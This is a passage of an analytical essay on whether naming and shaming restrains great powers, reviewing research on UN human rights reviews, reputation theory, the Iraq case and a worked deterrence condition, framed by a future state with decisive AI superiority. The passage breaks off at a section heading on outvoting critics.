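# Does naming and shaming restrain powerful states? The evidence, and what it implies for a state with decisive AI superiority

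## What naming and shaming is, and how it could restrain a state

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a state as the violator of a norm in order to press it to change. Human rights organisations, newspapers, international bodies and other governments all do it. They usually criticise killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by a government, but the method is also used over wars, trade and the environment. Scholars disagree about how often it works. A harder question is whether it works on great powers, meaning states whose military and economic resources let them act against the wishes of most others. Today these are chiefly the United States, China and Russia, and the case researchers have studied most is the United States after its invasion of Iraq in 2003.

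The question also matters because a state might one day lead in artificial intelligence by so much that no other state or coalition could resist it. Its concern for its reputation would then be one of the few outside checks on it. No such state exists yet, but researchers can study how much reputation has restrained the strongest states until now.

*Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015) points out that shaming is public by definition, because it needs an audience to work. A private protest from one foreign minister to another is not shaming. The audience is anyone whose reaction could harm the criticised state (the target), including its own citizens, other governments, buyers, investors and travellers. Canadian Lawyer quotes Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, as saying that the best audience to reach is the public of the country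 where the abuse happens. He adds that foreign publics help if their governments have aid or trade to bargain with.

A state's reputation is what an audience believes about how that state will behave, based on its past conduct. A reputational cost is what the state loses when an audience thinks worse of it and acts on that belief. If foreigners tell a pollster that they dislike a country but keep buying its goods and hosting its troops, the country's image is worse but it has not yet suffered a reputational cost. Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to get what one wants through attraction, without coercion or payment. It overlaps with reputation but is not the same thing, since one government can trust another to keep its word without finding it attractive.

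The United Nations publicly reviews its members' human rights records through the Universal Periodic Review (UPR). The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, runs the process and reviews each of the 193 UN members about every four and a half years. Lane and Storey (2026), in *Achieving Universality*, describe four phases. First, the state writes a report on itself after consulting interested groups. It then appears before a working group, where any other UN member may question it and make recommendations. Next, it responds to each recommendation. Finally, it is supposed to carry out the ones it accepted. Human rights groups can submit their own reports and lobby delegations, but they may not speak during the questioning. The tone is politer than that of a press campaign, and no one can force a state to follow the recommendations. According to Lane and Storey, the procedure depends on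 each state expecting the others to submit to it too.

### Five steps from criticism to restraint

Criticism restrains a state only if someone exposes the abuse, an audience judges it wrong and withholds something the state wants, the loss matters to the state's leaders, and they change course. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Human rights groups routinely expose abuses. *Sticks and Stones* (2008), by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, gives the example of an Amnesty International press release from October 2007, which accused the Angolan police of unlawful arrests, torture and killings, and the government of leaving nearly all of it unpunished.

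A judgement needs a standard that the audience shares. Early that month the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution deploring the violent repression of peaceful demonstrators in Myanmar. The Council, a body of governments most of which had no stake in the matter, thereby put on record that such a standard existed and that Myanmar's rulers had violated it.

Criticism can restrain a state by leading others to withhold money or cooperation. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) notes that investors who dislike a country's policies may stop investing there or demand a higher rate of interest. Those who withhold usually give something up too. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in UChicago News that governments have the most influence over their friends and allies, but must put their own security and economic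 benefits at risk to use it.

Leaders then weigh the loss against what the abuse gets them. Robert Mugabe, president of Zimbabwe until 2017, followed his foreign press coverage closely, according to Hafner-Burton, but he cared more about staying in power. During the 2008 election, his men beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted Tsvangirai's supporters until Tsvangirai withdrew.

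Grant and Keohane give farm subsidies as an example of powerful states changing course. The subsidies harmed very poor countries, and rich countries were spending about seven times as much on them as on development aid. In the trade talks that began at Doha, rich countries' governments found the subsidies hard to defend, partly because they had spent years criticising each other for them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) was moving "haltingly" towards limits. But Grant and Keohane acknowledge that poor countries were also refusing to sign trade agreements without concessions on subsidies. Embarrassment and hard bargaining pushed in the same direction, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

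Naming and shaming can also work in advance, because leaders who expect a penalty may never commit the abuse. But it can cause backlash, in which criticism strengthens support for the criticised conduct or makes that conduct worse. Terman's account in Public Seminar gives a small example. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and some people in China urged their government to give the American embassy in Beijing an address on "Snowden Street".

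In the American case at the UPR, the sequence stopped partway. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would not take part in its review, and that November it stayed away. The Council set a new date, 10 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Call for Scrutiny of United States' Rights Record* (2026) counts 192 submissions by rights groups on the American record. The United States stayed away again, becoming the first country to skip a review entirely. The European Union said it regretted the decision, and the Council postponed the review again, to the second half of January 2027, as Outlook India reported in *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed*. In *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked UN members to make sure the absence had consequences, but setting a third date hardly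 penalises the United States.

Asked for comment, a State Department spokesperson wrote that "we give no credibility to the agency", according to the Los Angeles Times in *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence of what leaders care about, since a government that did mind would have good reason to hide it. The lack of a penalty for missing the review is better evidence. Israel also missed a review, in January 2013, but appeared that October after months of diplomacy. Lane and Storey warn that if the United States faces no penalty for staying away, other dissatisfied governments may do the same.

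### Grant and Keohane on very powerful democracies

In 2005 the political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane made the argument about great powers that most needs testing. They define accountability as an arrangement in which some actors have a recognised right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and impose sanctions if they have not. They identify seven such mechanisms in world politics: hierarchical (a superior can dismiss a subordinate), supervisory (states oversee a body such as the World Bank), fiscal (a funder can cut a budget), legal (courts apply rules), market (investors and consumers go elsewhere), peer (counterparts rate one another and cooperate less with those they rate badly) and public reputational (a widely known reputation restrains an actor, even where no court, funder or superior has power over it).

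How many of these mechanisms apply to a state depends on its power. A poor country that needs foreign aid to balance its budget is at least partly accountable to its funders. A middling democracy with many ties to its neighbours, such as a member of the European Union, tries not to diverge from them. A very powerful democracy has no superior or funder, and international courts have little power over it. Grant and Keohane allow one large exception, the WTO, whose rulings bind even strong states. Otherwise, they conclude, the only external mechanisms that consistently apply to such a state across a range of issues are peer and public reputational accountability. Its own voters can still punish it, but they may care very little about what it does to foreigners.

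Grant and Keohane's claim that large and powerful states do not depend on markets looks too strong. The United States sells a good part of its public debt to foreigners, and its companies sell goods almost everywhere. Trade and investment data can help to show whether foreign lenders and customers punish the country for its conduct.

Grant and Keohane then apply the argument to Iraq. In the months before the invasion, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. This tactic, called soft balancing, failed. Grant and Keohane conclude that peers and publics can hardly impose a penalty without firm agreement on what counts as legitimate behaviour. They add that a powerful state can ignore the penalty altogether if it has large material resources, including force, and if its own public does not turn on its leaders when foreigners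 criticise them. Such a state "may be largely immune from sanctions, as the United States was in 2003".

That judgement concerns a single episode, in an article published less than two years after the invasion, and Grant and Keohane did not test it against other cases. Their own example of harm to a state's public reputation is the damage that unilateral action did to American soft power, so they must mean that the harm did not amount to a sanction able to restrain the United States, rather than that there was none. Some of the harm could have come later, which is why the diplomatic record of the years after the invasion matters. The condition about the home public can also be tested. Keohane had included elections in an earlier list of eight mechanisms, but he and Grant dropped them because the world has no common electorate. Elections still matter under this condition, because the United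 States would be less immune if foreign criticism did move American voters.

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from what they call negotiation constraints, the compromises a state makes because it needs others to cooperate. They think these constraints matter more than any accountability mechanism for relatively powerful states, although the stronger the state, the less they bind it on any one issue. The two are easy to confuse in practice. A government that gives way amid loud criticism may do so because it needs an airbase rather than out of concern for its reputation.

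### Image, cost and conduct

Arguments about whether shaming works often treat three different outcomes as one. Shaming can damage a state's image, so that people think worse of it. It can cause a material loss, meaning the loss of something countable, such as investment, sales, visitors, votes in an international body or troops for a joint operation. It can also change the state's conduct, so that the abuse stops or lessens.

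None of them guarantees the next. In 2000, Israel drew more than two dozen condemning news releases from Amnesty International, critical articles in *The Economist* and *Newsweek*, and resolutions from the UN's human rights commission, but Hafner-Burton reports that the abuses continued. A government can also pay a higher interest rate and keep its policy. Conduct may improve for reasons unrelated to critics, or improve only on paper. Hafner-Burton observes that some governments find it easier to hold an election or pass a law than to stop policemen and militias from killing people.

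Campaigners aim at more than one of these at once. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* describes such campaigns as attempts to harm both the target's material interests and its reputation. This is a sensible tactic, but it makes success easy to claim. People can cite opinion polls to show that the Iraq war hurt the United States, or the troops who stayed to show that it made no difference, and be right in either case.

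### Which evidence bears on which step

Researchers measure exposure by counting publications about a state. Hafner-Burton's data, for instance, give Iran a score of nineteen for 2000 because Amnesty issued eight press releases and eleven background reports on it that year. These counts do not show whether anyone paid attention. Opinion polls show whether an audience thinks worse of a state. Survey experiments, in which researchers show foreign criticism to some respondents but not others, are better at showing whether the criticism was the cause, and they bear directly on Grant and Keohane's condition about the home public. Evidence of what audiences withhold from a state comes from figures on trade, investment and travel, and from records of what governments agreed or refused to do.

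Most cross-national statistical studies relate exposure directly to conduct, without examining the steps between them. Hafner-Burton compared criticism with later repression in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Such studies face a selection problem, because critics shame states that abuse people, so shaming and abuse are correlated whatever effect shaming has. They also estimate an average over many countries, only two or three of which are great powers. One of Hafner-Burton's two measures of repression comes from the yearly reports of the US State Department, which is part of the government of one of those powers. That measure covers killing, torture and imprisonment by a government, but not the invasion of another country.

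The evidence so far is inconclusive even for ordinary states. A research review in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* covers 23 reports, only two of them specifically on mass atrocities. It found mixed results and limited evidence about what makes shaming effective. Political scientist Jack Snyder (2019) considers the theory behind shaming even weaker than the findings.

It is hard to establish whether a loss mattered to leaders. Researchers have to build case histories from memoirs, internal papers and the timing of decisions, and governments rarely open the relevant files while the people concerned are still in office. Deterrence is even harder to detect, because counts of abuses don't include those that leaders considered but dropped for fear of the reaction.

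## What theories of reputation predict about powerful states

Because deterrence is hard to observe, much of the scholarship on reputation and great powers is theory. Most of it grew out of the study of treaties. Governments usually keep their agreements even though no world police force makes them, and many scholars think they do so partly to protect their reputations.

### Why a selfish government might keep its word

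Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), assumes that governments are rational and selfish, and asks why they still obey rules that work against them on the issue at hand. He imagines a member of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, whose makers of nuts and bolts want a quota on imports. On that issue alone, a quota would suit the government. But its trading partners would notice the violation, think worse of the country, and might refuse to open their markets to its semiconductors. That risk may lead the government to decide against the quota.

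Reputation matters because governments cannot see each other's intentions. Keohane compares them with buyers of used cars, who know less than the seller and sometimes walk away from a good deal for fear of a bad one. A government known for keeping its promises can get agreements that others would refuse to make with one they distrust. On this view, critics who name and shame a state give its potential partners information about it.

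Keohane's examples of states that complied with rules they found restrictive include the United States, which followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years before breaking them unilaterally in August 1971. So a very powerful state may put up with a rule for years, although we cannot tell from this episode whether the United States did so to protect its reputation.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman makes the idea more exact in *Reputation and International Law* (2006). He supposes that keeping a promise requires some sacrifice from a state, leaving aside any effect on its reputation. Other governments expect a state with a good reputation to keep the promise if the sacrifice is below X, and a state with a bad reputation to keep it only if the sacrifice is below a smaller amount, Y. They revise their opinion only when the state surprises them. Its reputation improves if it complies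 when they expected a violation, and suffers if it breaks a promise they expected it to keep. Iceland's reputation would not improve if it promised not to invade Lesotho and kept its word, because nobody expected an invasion.

A violation that everyone expected therefore doesn't damage a state's reputation. This could help great powers. If other governments already assume that a great power will ignore a rule whenever its security is at stake, they learn nothing new from another violation. But Guzman also expects a state to take more care of its reputation if it has more agreements still to make, and great powers make a lot of agreements. So his model doesn't settle whether reputation restrains strong states more or less than weak ones.

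Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) claims that reputation is a major reason, and perhaps the main one, why states obey international law. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that he means a reputation for complying with obligations, which differs from a reputation as a good global citizen. A state can meet all its obligations and still be seen as a bad global citizen because it refuses to take on others, for instance by staying out of the International Criminal Court or the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Human rights campaigns often attack a state's reputation as a good citizen, but the rationalist theory mostly explains why a state would protect its reputation as a reliable partner. The theory therefore gives reason to expect such campaigns to work only if damage to a state's reputation as a good citizen also makes it seem a less reliable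 partner.

### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations, so when a government tortures prisoners, other governments usually have no reason to think it will also cheat on tariffs.

Their argument starts from the fact that the burden of keeping an agreement changes over time. A recession can make a trade agreement hard to keep without affecting a treaty about pesticides. A state breaks an agreement when the burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it, so a small increase is enough to make it break the agreements it values least. A partner that sees a violation should therefore worry about its own agreement only if the same kinds of trouble affect both agreements and the violator values the partner's agreement no more than the one it broke.

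Downs and Jones note that when they wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation dealt with it according to their own experience. When a small number of Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker complained that this had damaged American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he urged anyone to reassure Germany that the United States would still defend it, since the Germans would never have supposed that Washington valued the two commitments equally.

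If this is right, a great power can break its word to a small country with little damage to its reputation, because its more important partners learn nothing about how it will treat them. Only other small countries have reason to worry. A state that breaks its word to a great power alarms nearly everyone, since most of its other partners matter less to it than the great power does. Downs and Jones call it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to the states that need it least. They add that small and developing states tend to suffer heavily for their own violations.

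Downs and Jones limit this argument to agreements whose benefits a state can deny to a particular partner, such as trade deals and alliances. A violation of a human rights treaty affects every member alike, so the important factor is how highly the violator valued the treaty. They expect reputation to restrain states least in human rights and environmental protection, because other states can infer little from a violation there about how the violator will behave elsewhere.

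Governments do sometimes punish abuses through trade, as they did with South Africa under apartheid. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty. Governments imposed the sanctions to force a change, not because they feared South Africa would break its trade agreements. The motive makes little difference to a government deciding whether to commit an abuse, since that government loses the market either way. But such penalties are rare. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO over human rights, while most states made no threats. Downs and Jones also expect these penalties to work less well on larger and more powerful targets.

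Guzman replies that having separate reputations for separate issues concentrates the effect of reputation without removing it. If America's reputation on trade depends only on what it does in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more. He accepts that the effect is weaker where a state expects little from future agreements, and gives the United States on the environment as an example. His reply preserves the general case that reputation supports international law, but it is less help to anyone trying to stop torture.

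The political scientist Judith Kelley thinks Downs and Jones define reputation too narrowly. *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* (Kelley 2017) argues that some conduct reveals a general disregard for others and so damages a state's reputation on every issue. When Mugabe's government razed slums in 2005, she writes, people thought worse of how he governed as a whole. That seems plausible, but Zimbabwe was a weak state already becoming isolated, so the case does not show that a state whose trade and protection others needed would suffer the same damage.

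### Governments that will not be there to pay

Brewster has a different objection, which is that a state's reputation depends on decisions made by governments that may soon be out of office. A government with two years left can largely ignore any losses that come later. Political parties last longer than their leaders, but they also have to win elections. Even a dictator may discount the future heavily if he faces a revolt.

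Foreign audiences also know that governments change. Brewster's example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, where critics said the Bush administration had damaged America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions. How hard the damage would be to repair depends on what foreigners blamed for it. If they blamed the administration, a new president with other views could repair it fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, Americans would have to elect more moderate leaders several times. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president so much discretion in wartime, the damage might be impossible to repair in the short term. A president would then also have little reason to protect the country's reputation, since he could do little to change it.

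Excluding a violator can also hurt the states that exclude it. For example, expelling a polluter from a climate treaty would do more harm to the climate than letting it stay. Brewster makes this point about treaties that need wide membership in general, but it applies most strongly to the largest states, because their absence does the most harm.

She also complains that the theory can explain any outcome. In 2002 the Bush administration imposed steel tariffs in violation of WTO law. One could use Guzman's theory to argue that the tariffs hurt American credibility on trade, security and human rights for years, or that they hurt it only on trade in politically sensitive goods such as steel. The same problem arises with Iraq. Supporters of a theory can attribute any good behaviour to fear for reputation, and any bad behaviour to too little fear, unless the theory specifies beforehand how large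 a loss to expect and what would make it larger.

### Whether a dominant state needs consent

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that reputation constrains a state very little under unipolarity, when that state is far more powerful than any other, as the United States was after the Soviet Union collapsed. A contributor to the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, in its 2011 special issue *World Out of Balance*, summarises their view of Iraq. The damage to America's reputation that people had feared did not appear, because states kept working with Washington where it suited them or where they had to. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the United States could push for changes to the international system, even alone, without other states combining against it or refusing to cooperate.

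But cooperation can continue on worse terms. A government that still works with Washington may send fewer troops or ask for more in return, and one that cooperates only because it has no alternative may stop once it has one. The book also came out only five years after the invasion.

Martha Finnemore, another political scientist, starts from the opposite observation, that dominant states often fail to get their way despite their power. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), she argues that a dominant state needs legitimacy, meaning that others accept its power as rightful, to use that power effectively. Only others can grant legitimacy, so a state that seeks it gives them some influence. The state usually seeks legitimacy through laws and international institutions, which it then finds hard to control. Once it has professed principles, it will also be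 tempted to break them.

Finnemore thinks that this hypocrisy erodes legitimacy when it is unrestrained, but that a moderate amount lets a state combine its ideals with its interests. Even ideals that a state often betrays can have lasting effects, and she cites decades of American hypocrisy about democracy and human rights as an example. Shaming depends partly on such ideals, because critics can hold a government to principles it has professed.

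The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a loss. Brooks and Wohlforth look at whether partners leave or join forces against the dominant state. Finnemore looks at how well a state can use its power when others do not accept that power. Suppose an ally sends troops to Iraq only after Washington promises it aid. Brooks and Wohlforth could count that as continued cooperation. Finnemore could reply that the United States had to pay for support it once got by asking. To decide between them, we would need to compare what the United States paid for votes, bases and troops before and after 2003.

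Brooks and Wohlforth's argument in *World Out of Balance* would also be wrong if abuses made other states afraid. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, proposes that a state that violates international law may come to look like a security threat. Other states might then arm or form alliances against it, which even a great power would have to take into account. Brooks and Wohlforth think the United States could avoid this kind of reaction.

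### Who is doing the criticising

Terman's relational theory, set out in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), holds that the effect of criticism depends on the critic's relationship with the target. She stresses that friends and allies have influence, and that adversaries are quick to condemn and often make matters worse.

She told UChicago News that states depend on one another for trade, security and recognition. Criticism from a valued partner puts these at risk, so it harms the target more than criticism from a rival, which has less to withhold. A partner's criticism is also more credible, because the target can dismiss a rival's as a cynical attack. Rivals may condemn an abuse whether or not they care about the norm, because doing so gives them an advantage.

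According to Terman, a target may comply, deflect the criticism by minimising or justifying what it did, or defy its critics, sometimes by committing more of the same abuse. Aloisi's (2024) review of Terman's book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, describes two cases. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, the United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia harshly. Terman nevertheless credits American criticism with the release of some Saudi political prisoners, and thinks more pressure from the Biden administration would have brought further reforms. When North American and European governments condemned Iran's decision to stone Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death for adultery, Iran instead accused them of spreading propaganda and pointed to the death penalty in the United States.

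The contrast fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. We do not know what Saudi Arabia would have done under more pressure, and the two countries differ in many ways besides their relations with Washington. The United States was also the stronger partner in the Saudi case, and criticism from a weaker ally might have achieved less.

That matters for great powers because their allies are nearly always weaker than they are. The governments best placed to influence the United States rely on it for protection and risk a lot by offending it. Terman's theory suggests that they will often stay quiet or criticise gently, a pattern she and Erik Voeten looked for in UPR records. Governments that don't rely on the United States can speak freely, but it has little reason to listen to them. The theory allows for exceptions when a weaker ally has something the great power badly needs, such as an airbase.

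### A condition for deterrence

These theories mostly disagree about how large certain quantities are, so it helps to put them into one condition. The prospect of criticism deters a state from an abuse if

B < H + p·q·r·V·w

Here B is what the leaders expect to gain from the abuse, and H is what they expect to lose at home, for instance in votes. The remaining terms make up the expected loss abroad. p is the chance that someone exposes the abuse, q is the share of the state's partners who judge it wrong, and r is the chance that such a partner then withholds cooperation. V is the total value of all the partners' cooperation, and w is the weight the leaders give to losing it, from 0 if they do not care to 1 if they count it in full.

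The factors abroad multiply, so foreign partners deter nothing if any one of them is zero.

The numbers in this table are invented, and they serve only to show how the condition works.

| | Dependent state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the abuse (B) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost at home (H) | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of partners who judge it wrong (q) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that such a partner withholds cooperation (r) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
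| Value of cooperation (V) | 100 | 40 |
| Leaders' weight on it (w) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost abroad (p·q·r·V·w) | 19.2 | about 1.5 |
| Does the prospect of criticism deter it? | Yes | No |

In both cases, partners are equally likely to learn of the abuse, the same share of them condemn it, and leaders care equally about losing cooperation. The prospect of losing cooperation does not deter the great power because its partners are less willing to withhold it and because the great power needs it less. The great power will hold back only if its leaders would face a domestic penalty greater than about 8.5.

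More publicity would not change this. Even if exposure were certain, every partner judged the act wrong, and the leaders gave the loss its full weight, the expected loss abroad would be only 0.1 × 40, or 4. Campaigners can do a lot to expose an abuse and persuade people that it is wrong, but they have less influence over whether other governments act. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, the chance that a disapproving partner withholds cooperation would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.65 to deter the great power. This is why Grant and Keohane's condition about the home public matters so much.

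With the same numbers, deterrence can easily fail even for the dependent state. If Downs and Jones are right, distrust may affect only part of its cooperation with others. If that part is worth 30 of the 100, the expected loss falls to about 5.8 and the state goes ahead with the abuse. Brewster's point about short terms of office concerns w. If the leaders expect to leave soon and w drops to 0.4, the expected loss is 9.6, just too little to deter them.

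Brooks and Wohlforth's view implies that r, and perhaps V, is small for a dominant state. Finnemore could answer that V is much larger than it looks, because it includes the acceptance that lets a state use its power effectively. If V were 300 for the great power, the expected loss would be about 11.5, enough to deter it even if its partners were no more willing to act against it than before. She would still have to show that leaders foresee the loss and care about it, since legitimacy may take years to erode.

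On Terman's account, r and V differ between partners, so we should calculate the expected loss for each partner and add the results. A rival that gives the state nothing adds nothing to the total, however harshly it criticizes the state, while one important ally could account for most of the loss.

Foreign criticism can also help a leader at home, if voters reward the leader for standing up to foreigners. H is then negative. An H of −10 would cut the dependent state's total to 9.2, and criticism would no longer deter it. Survey experiments have tested whether citizens react this way. Kelley suggests they might in some cases, because people at home may not share the standard that foreigners apply. Australia's government drew international criticism for turning back refugees at sea, but many Australians approved of the policy.

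### What the condition leaves out

Leaders may want other countries' respect for its own sake, a motive the condition does not include. Kelley argues that governments value a good reputation partly because it lets them feel that they belong among respected states. In 2001 the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking gave Kazakhstan the lowest rating. The Kazakh government had not treated trafficking as a priority, but senior officials grew concerned and contacts with the American embassy increased sharply. Larry Napper, then the US ambassador, said that Kazakhstan wanted very much to be seen as a modern country.

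In this case, though, a great power was criticizing Kazakhstan, a weaker state. A low rating could also put aid at risk, so it is hard to separate concern for reputation from concern for money. For stronger states, Kelley asserts that concern for reputation curbed the American use of torture, and that it inconveniences China without stopping repression there. These are brief remarks in a theoretical chapter, and confirming them would take detailed case histories.

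We could add a term for status to the right-hand side of the condition. In the example, status would have to be worth about 8.5 to the great power's leaders to deter them, and the theory doesn't rule that out. Even Downs and Jones say in a footnote that human rights violations might damage a state's social standing as much as other violations do. But Kelley notes that some leaders want a reputation for ruthlessness or unpredictability, and for them the status term would be negative.

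The condition also treats each partner's decision as separate, but governments watch one another, and each is more willing to act if others will join it. This matters most when the target is a great power, because a small country that acts alone loses a lot and does the great power little harm. A great power can also retaliate against the first government to act, which discourages the rest.

Finally, the condition depends entirely on what leaders estimate before they act, and they can be wrong. A government that underestimates the reaction will go ahead and suffer the loss, which may at most make later leaders more careful.

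## Which states get shamed, and how powerful ones avoid it

Leaders face consequences abroad for an abuse only if someone criticises them for it, and whether anyone does depends on more than how bad the abuse is. Human rights groups and news magazines write a great deal about powerful states. Organisations made up of governments are more hesitant to criticise them, and powerful states have several ways to discourage them further.

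### Rights groups and the press

Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, counted 10,075 background reports, which are long documents for specialists, and 3,208 press releases in Amnesty International's catalogue for 1986 to 2000. The United States was the subject of the most press releases, with 136, ahead of Israel and the occupied territories with 128. China had 115, Britain 103, and the Soviet Union and later Russia 80. Turkey was the subject of the most background reports, with 394, followed by the Soviet Union and Russia, China and the United States, with between 349 and 374 each.

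The severity of abuses alone cannot explain this ranking. Ron and colleagues report that Sudan's war killed about 1.26 million people in those years, more than any other war, yet Sudan is in neither top ten.

They ran a regression on 148 countries to separate power from abuse, and found that both drew Amnesty's attention, but repression drew far more. For each country and year, the regression relates the number of press releases and background reports to repression, war deaths, the size of the economy, army and population, foreign aid, press coverage and the previous year's count. It measures repression on a five-point scale that scholars derive from the yearly reports of Amnesty or the US State Department. The coefficients imply that one more point of repression went with 73 to 80 percent more press releases, while an economy ten times larger went with 34 to 47 percent more. A country's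 economy would therefore have to be 27 to 100 times larger to attract as many extra press releases as one more point of repression. The size of the economy made no clear difference to the number of background reports, and population made no clear difference to either kind of publication.

Staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch gave several reasons for writing about powerful states. One Amnesty manager said that "the fish stinks from the head", meaning that small countries copy large ones. A manager at Human Rights Watch thought American conduct at Guantánamo lowered standards everywhere far more than similar conduct by China or Egypt. Others wanted to answer the charge that Western groups only criticise poor or Muslim countries. Most of these reasons concern the effect on other countries or on Amnesty's own credibility, and staff could hold all of them without expecting the United States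 to change easily.

Journalists' interests also affect which states get shamed. One more article on a country's abuses, averaged over *The Economist* and *Newsweek*, was associated with about a quarter more Amnesty press releases on that country that year. Monthly data suggested that media coverage and Amnesty's press releases influenced each other. The United States, China and Russia were among the countries whose abuses each magazine covered most in the 1990s. *Shaping the Northern Media's Human Rights Coverage, 1986–2000* (Ramos, Ron and Thoms, 2007) found that, across 145 countries, the same two magazines reported more on richer ones.

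Press attention can also lower the quality of criticism. Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information politics versus organizational incentives*, argue that news coverage pushes groups such as Amnesty to comment even when their information is poor. A heavily covered country may attract some weak allegations along with the sound ones. The counts cover only abuses inside a country, such as executions or the mistreatment of prisoners, and they stop in 2000. They show that American power did not keep Amnesty quiet about American prisons, but they don't cover its response to the invasion of Iraq.

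### Governments judging governments

Governments have more to lose by shaming other states than Amnesty does. In 2019 Zeid Ra'ad al Hussein, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called world leaders "weak, short-sighted and mediocre" for staying silent about some of the worst violators (Duck of Minerva, *Shaming without naming*, 2019).

James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied which countries the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned between 1977 and 2001, and found that norms explained its choices better than its members' interests did. Yet in 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, concluded that states were seeking seats on the Commission to protect themselves or to criticise others, and the UN replaced it with the Human Rights Council the next year. Both conclusions can be right, because a body may condemn the more abusive countries on the whole while a few powerful ones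 regularly escape.

Lebovic and Voeten later argued that a condemnation showed both that a state's record was poor and that it could not gather enough support to block the vote. Great powers can usually find that support.

The UPR shows more closely how friendly states treat each other, because each recommendation names the state that made it and the state under review has to answer it. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions and scored each from 1, for praise or a very mild request, to 3, for a demand that the state change what it does. They measured how close two governments were by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly.

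Reviewers went easier on governments close to them. When two governments were one standard deviation closer (a typical amount of variation between pairs), the average severity was 0.13 points lower on a three-point scale. Formal military allies were about 0.04 points gentler with each other, and arms buyers were 0.09 points gentler with their suppliers. None of these differences is large, and Terman and Voeten still counted 1,454 recommendations of the harshest kind from one military ally to another.

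States were also more likely to accept criticism from friends. Among recommendations of the same severity on the same kind of issue, the state under review was six percentage points more likely to accept one if the government making it was one standard deviation closer to it. For the harshest recommendations, the difference was eight points. Aid had no consistent effect, but states were more likely to accept recommendations from the countries that sold them arms.

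That last result offers little hope for restraining the United States, because it is usually the seller. A customer has much less to withhold than a supplier, which can stop deliveries. One African diplomat admitted that he would think twice before criticising Western donors such as the United States and Britain. Terman and Voeten did not separately estimate how great powers respond.

A government that accepts a recommendation has also only promised to carry it out. UPR Info, which collected the data, calculated that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 percent of those they did not. Some of that gap must exist because governments accept recommendations they already meant to carry out.

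States can go easier on their friends by choosing safer subjects as well as by softening their tone. Terman and Byun, in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), found that in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, states tend to criticise adversaries on issues that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and friends on issues that don't. An ally can therefore participate fully in a review without raising the abuses its partner most wants to continue.

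Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* defends the politics in such reviews as integral to the success of human rights work, though many people conclude from those politics that the reviews are corrupt. Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UN's human rights chief in 2003, told government delegates that calling each other political was "a bit like fish criticizing one another for being wet".

Reviews by independent experts may also depend on political alignment. In 2019, Sara Kahn-Nisser studied the UN Committee against Torture, a body of legal experts that reviews countries that have joined the convention against torture. She wrote a program to count the positive points and the points of concern in each of its reports between 2002 and 2017. The more often a country voted with the United States in the General Assembly, the more praise it got relative to criticism, but voting with China or Russia made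 no difference.

In 2014, for example, the Committee criticised Japan at length and Ukraine very little, although Ukraine's government was much more repressive. At the time, Japan was twice as likely as Ukraine to vote against the United States. Kahn-Nisser attributes the difference in criticism to the UN's dependence on American money. By her figures, the United States paid between 25 and 30 percent of the UN's budget. The UN human rights office relied on voluntary donations from governments to fund 60 percent of its mandatory work, so it had reason to avoid upsetting the largest donor.

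I would not put much weight on that explanation yet.

Kahn-Nisser warns against reading the correlation as cause and effect. In some of her models, more repressive countries got better reports. Donors' interests do not explain this, and it raises doubts about what the ratio of praise to criticism measures. Her results suggest that an expert body may go easier on a great power's friends, but applying them to the great power itself is an extrapolation, because she left the United States, China and Russia out of the analysis.

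### Outvoting the critics

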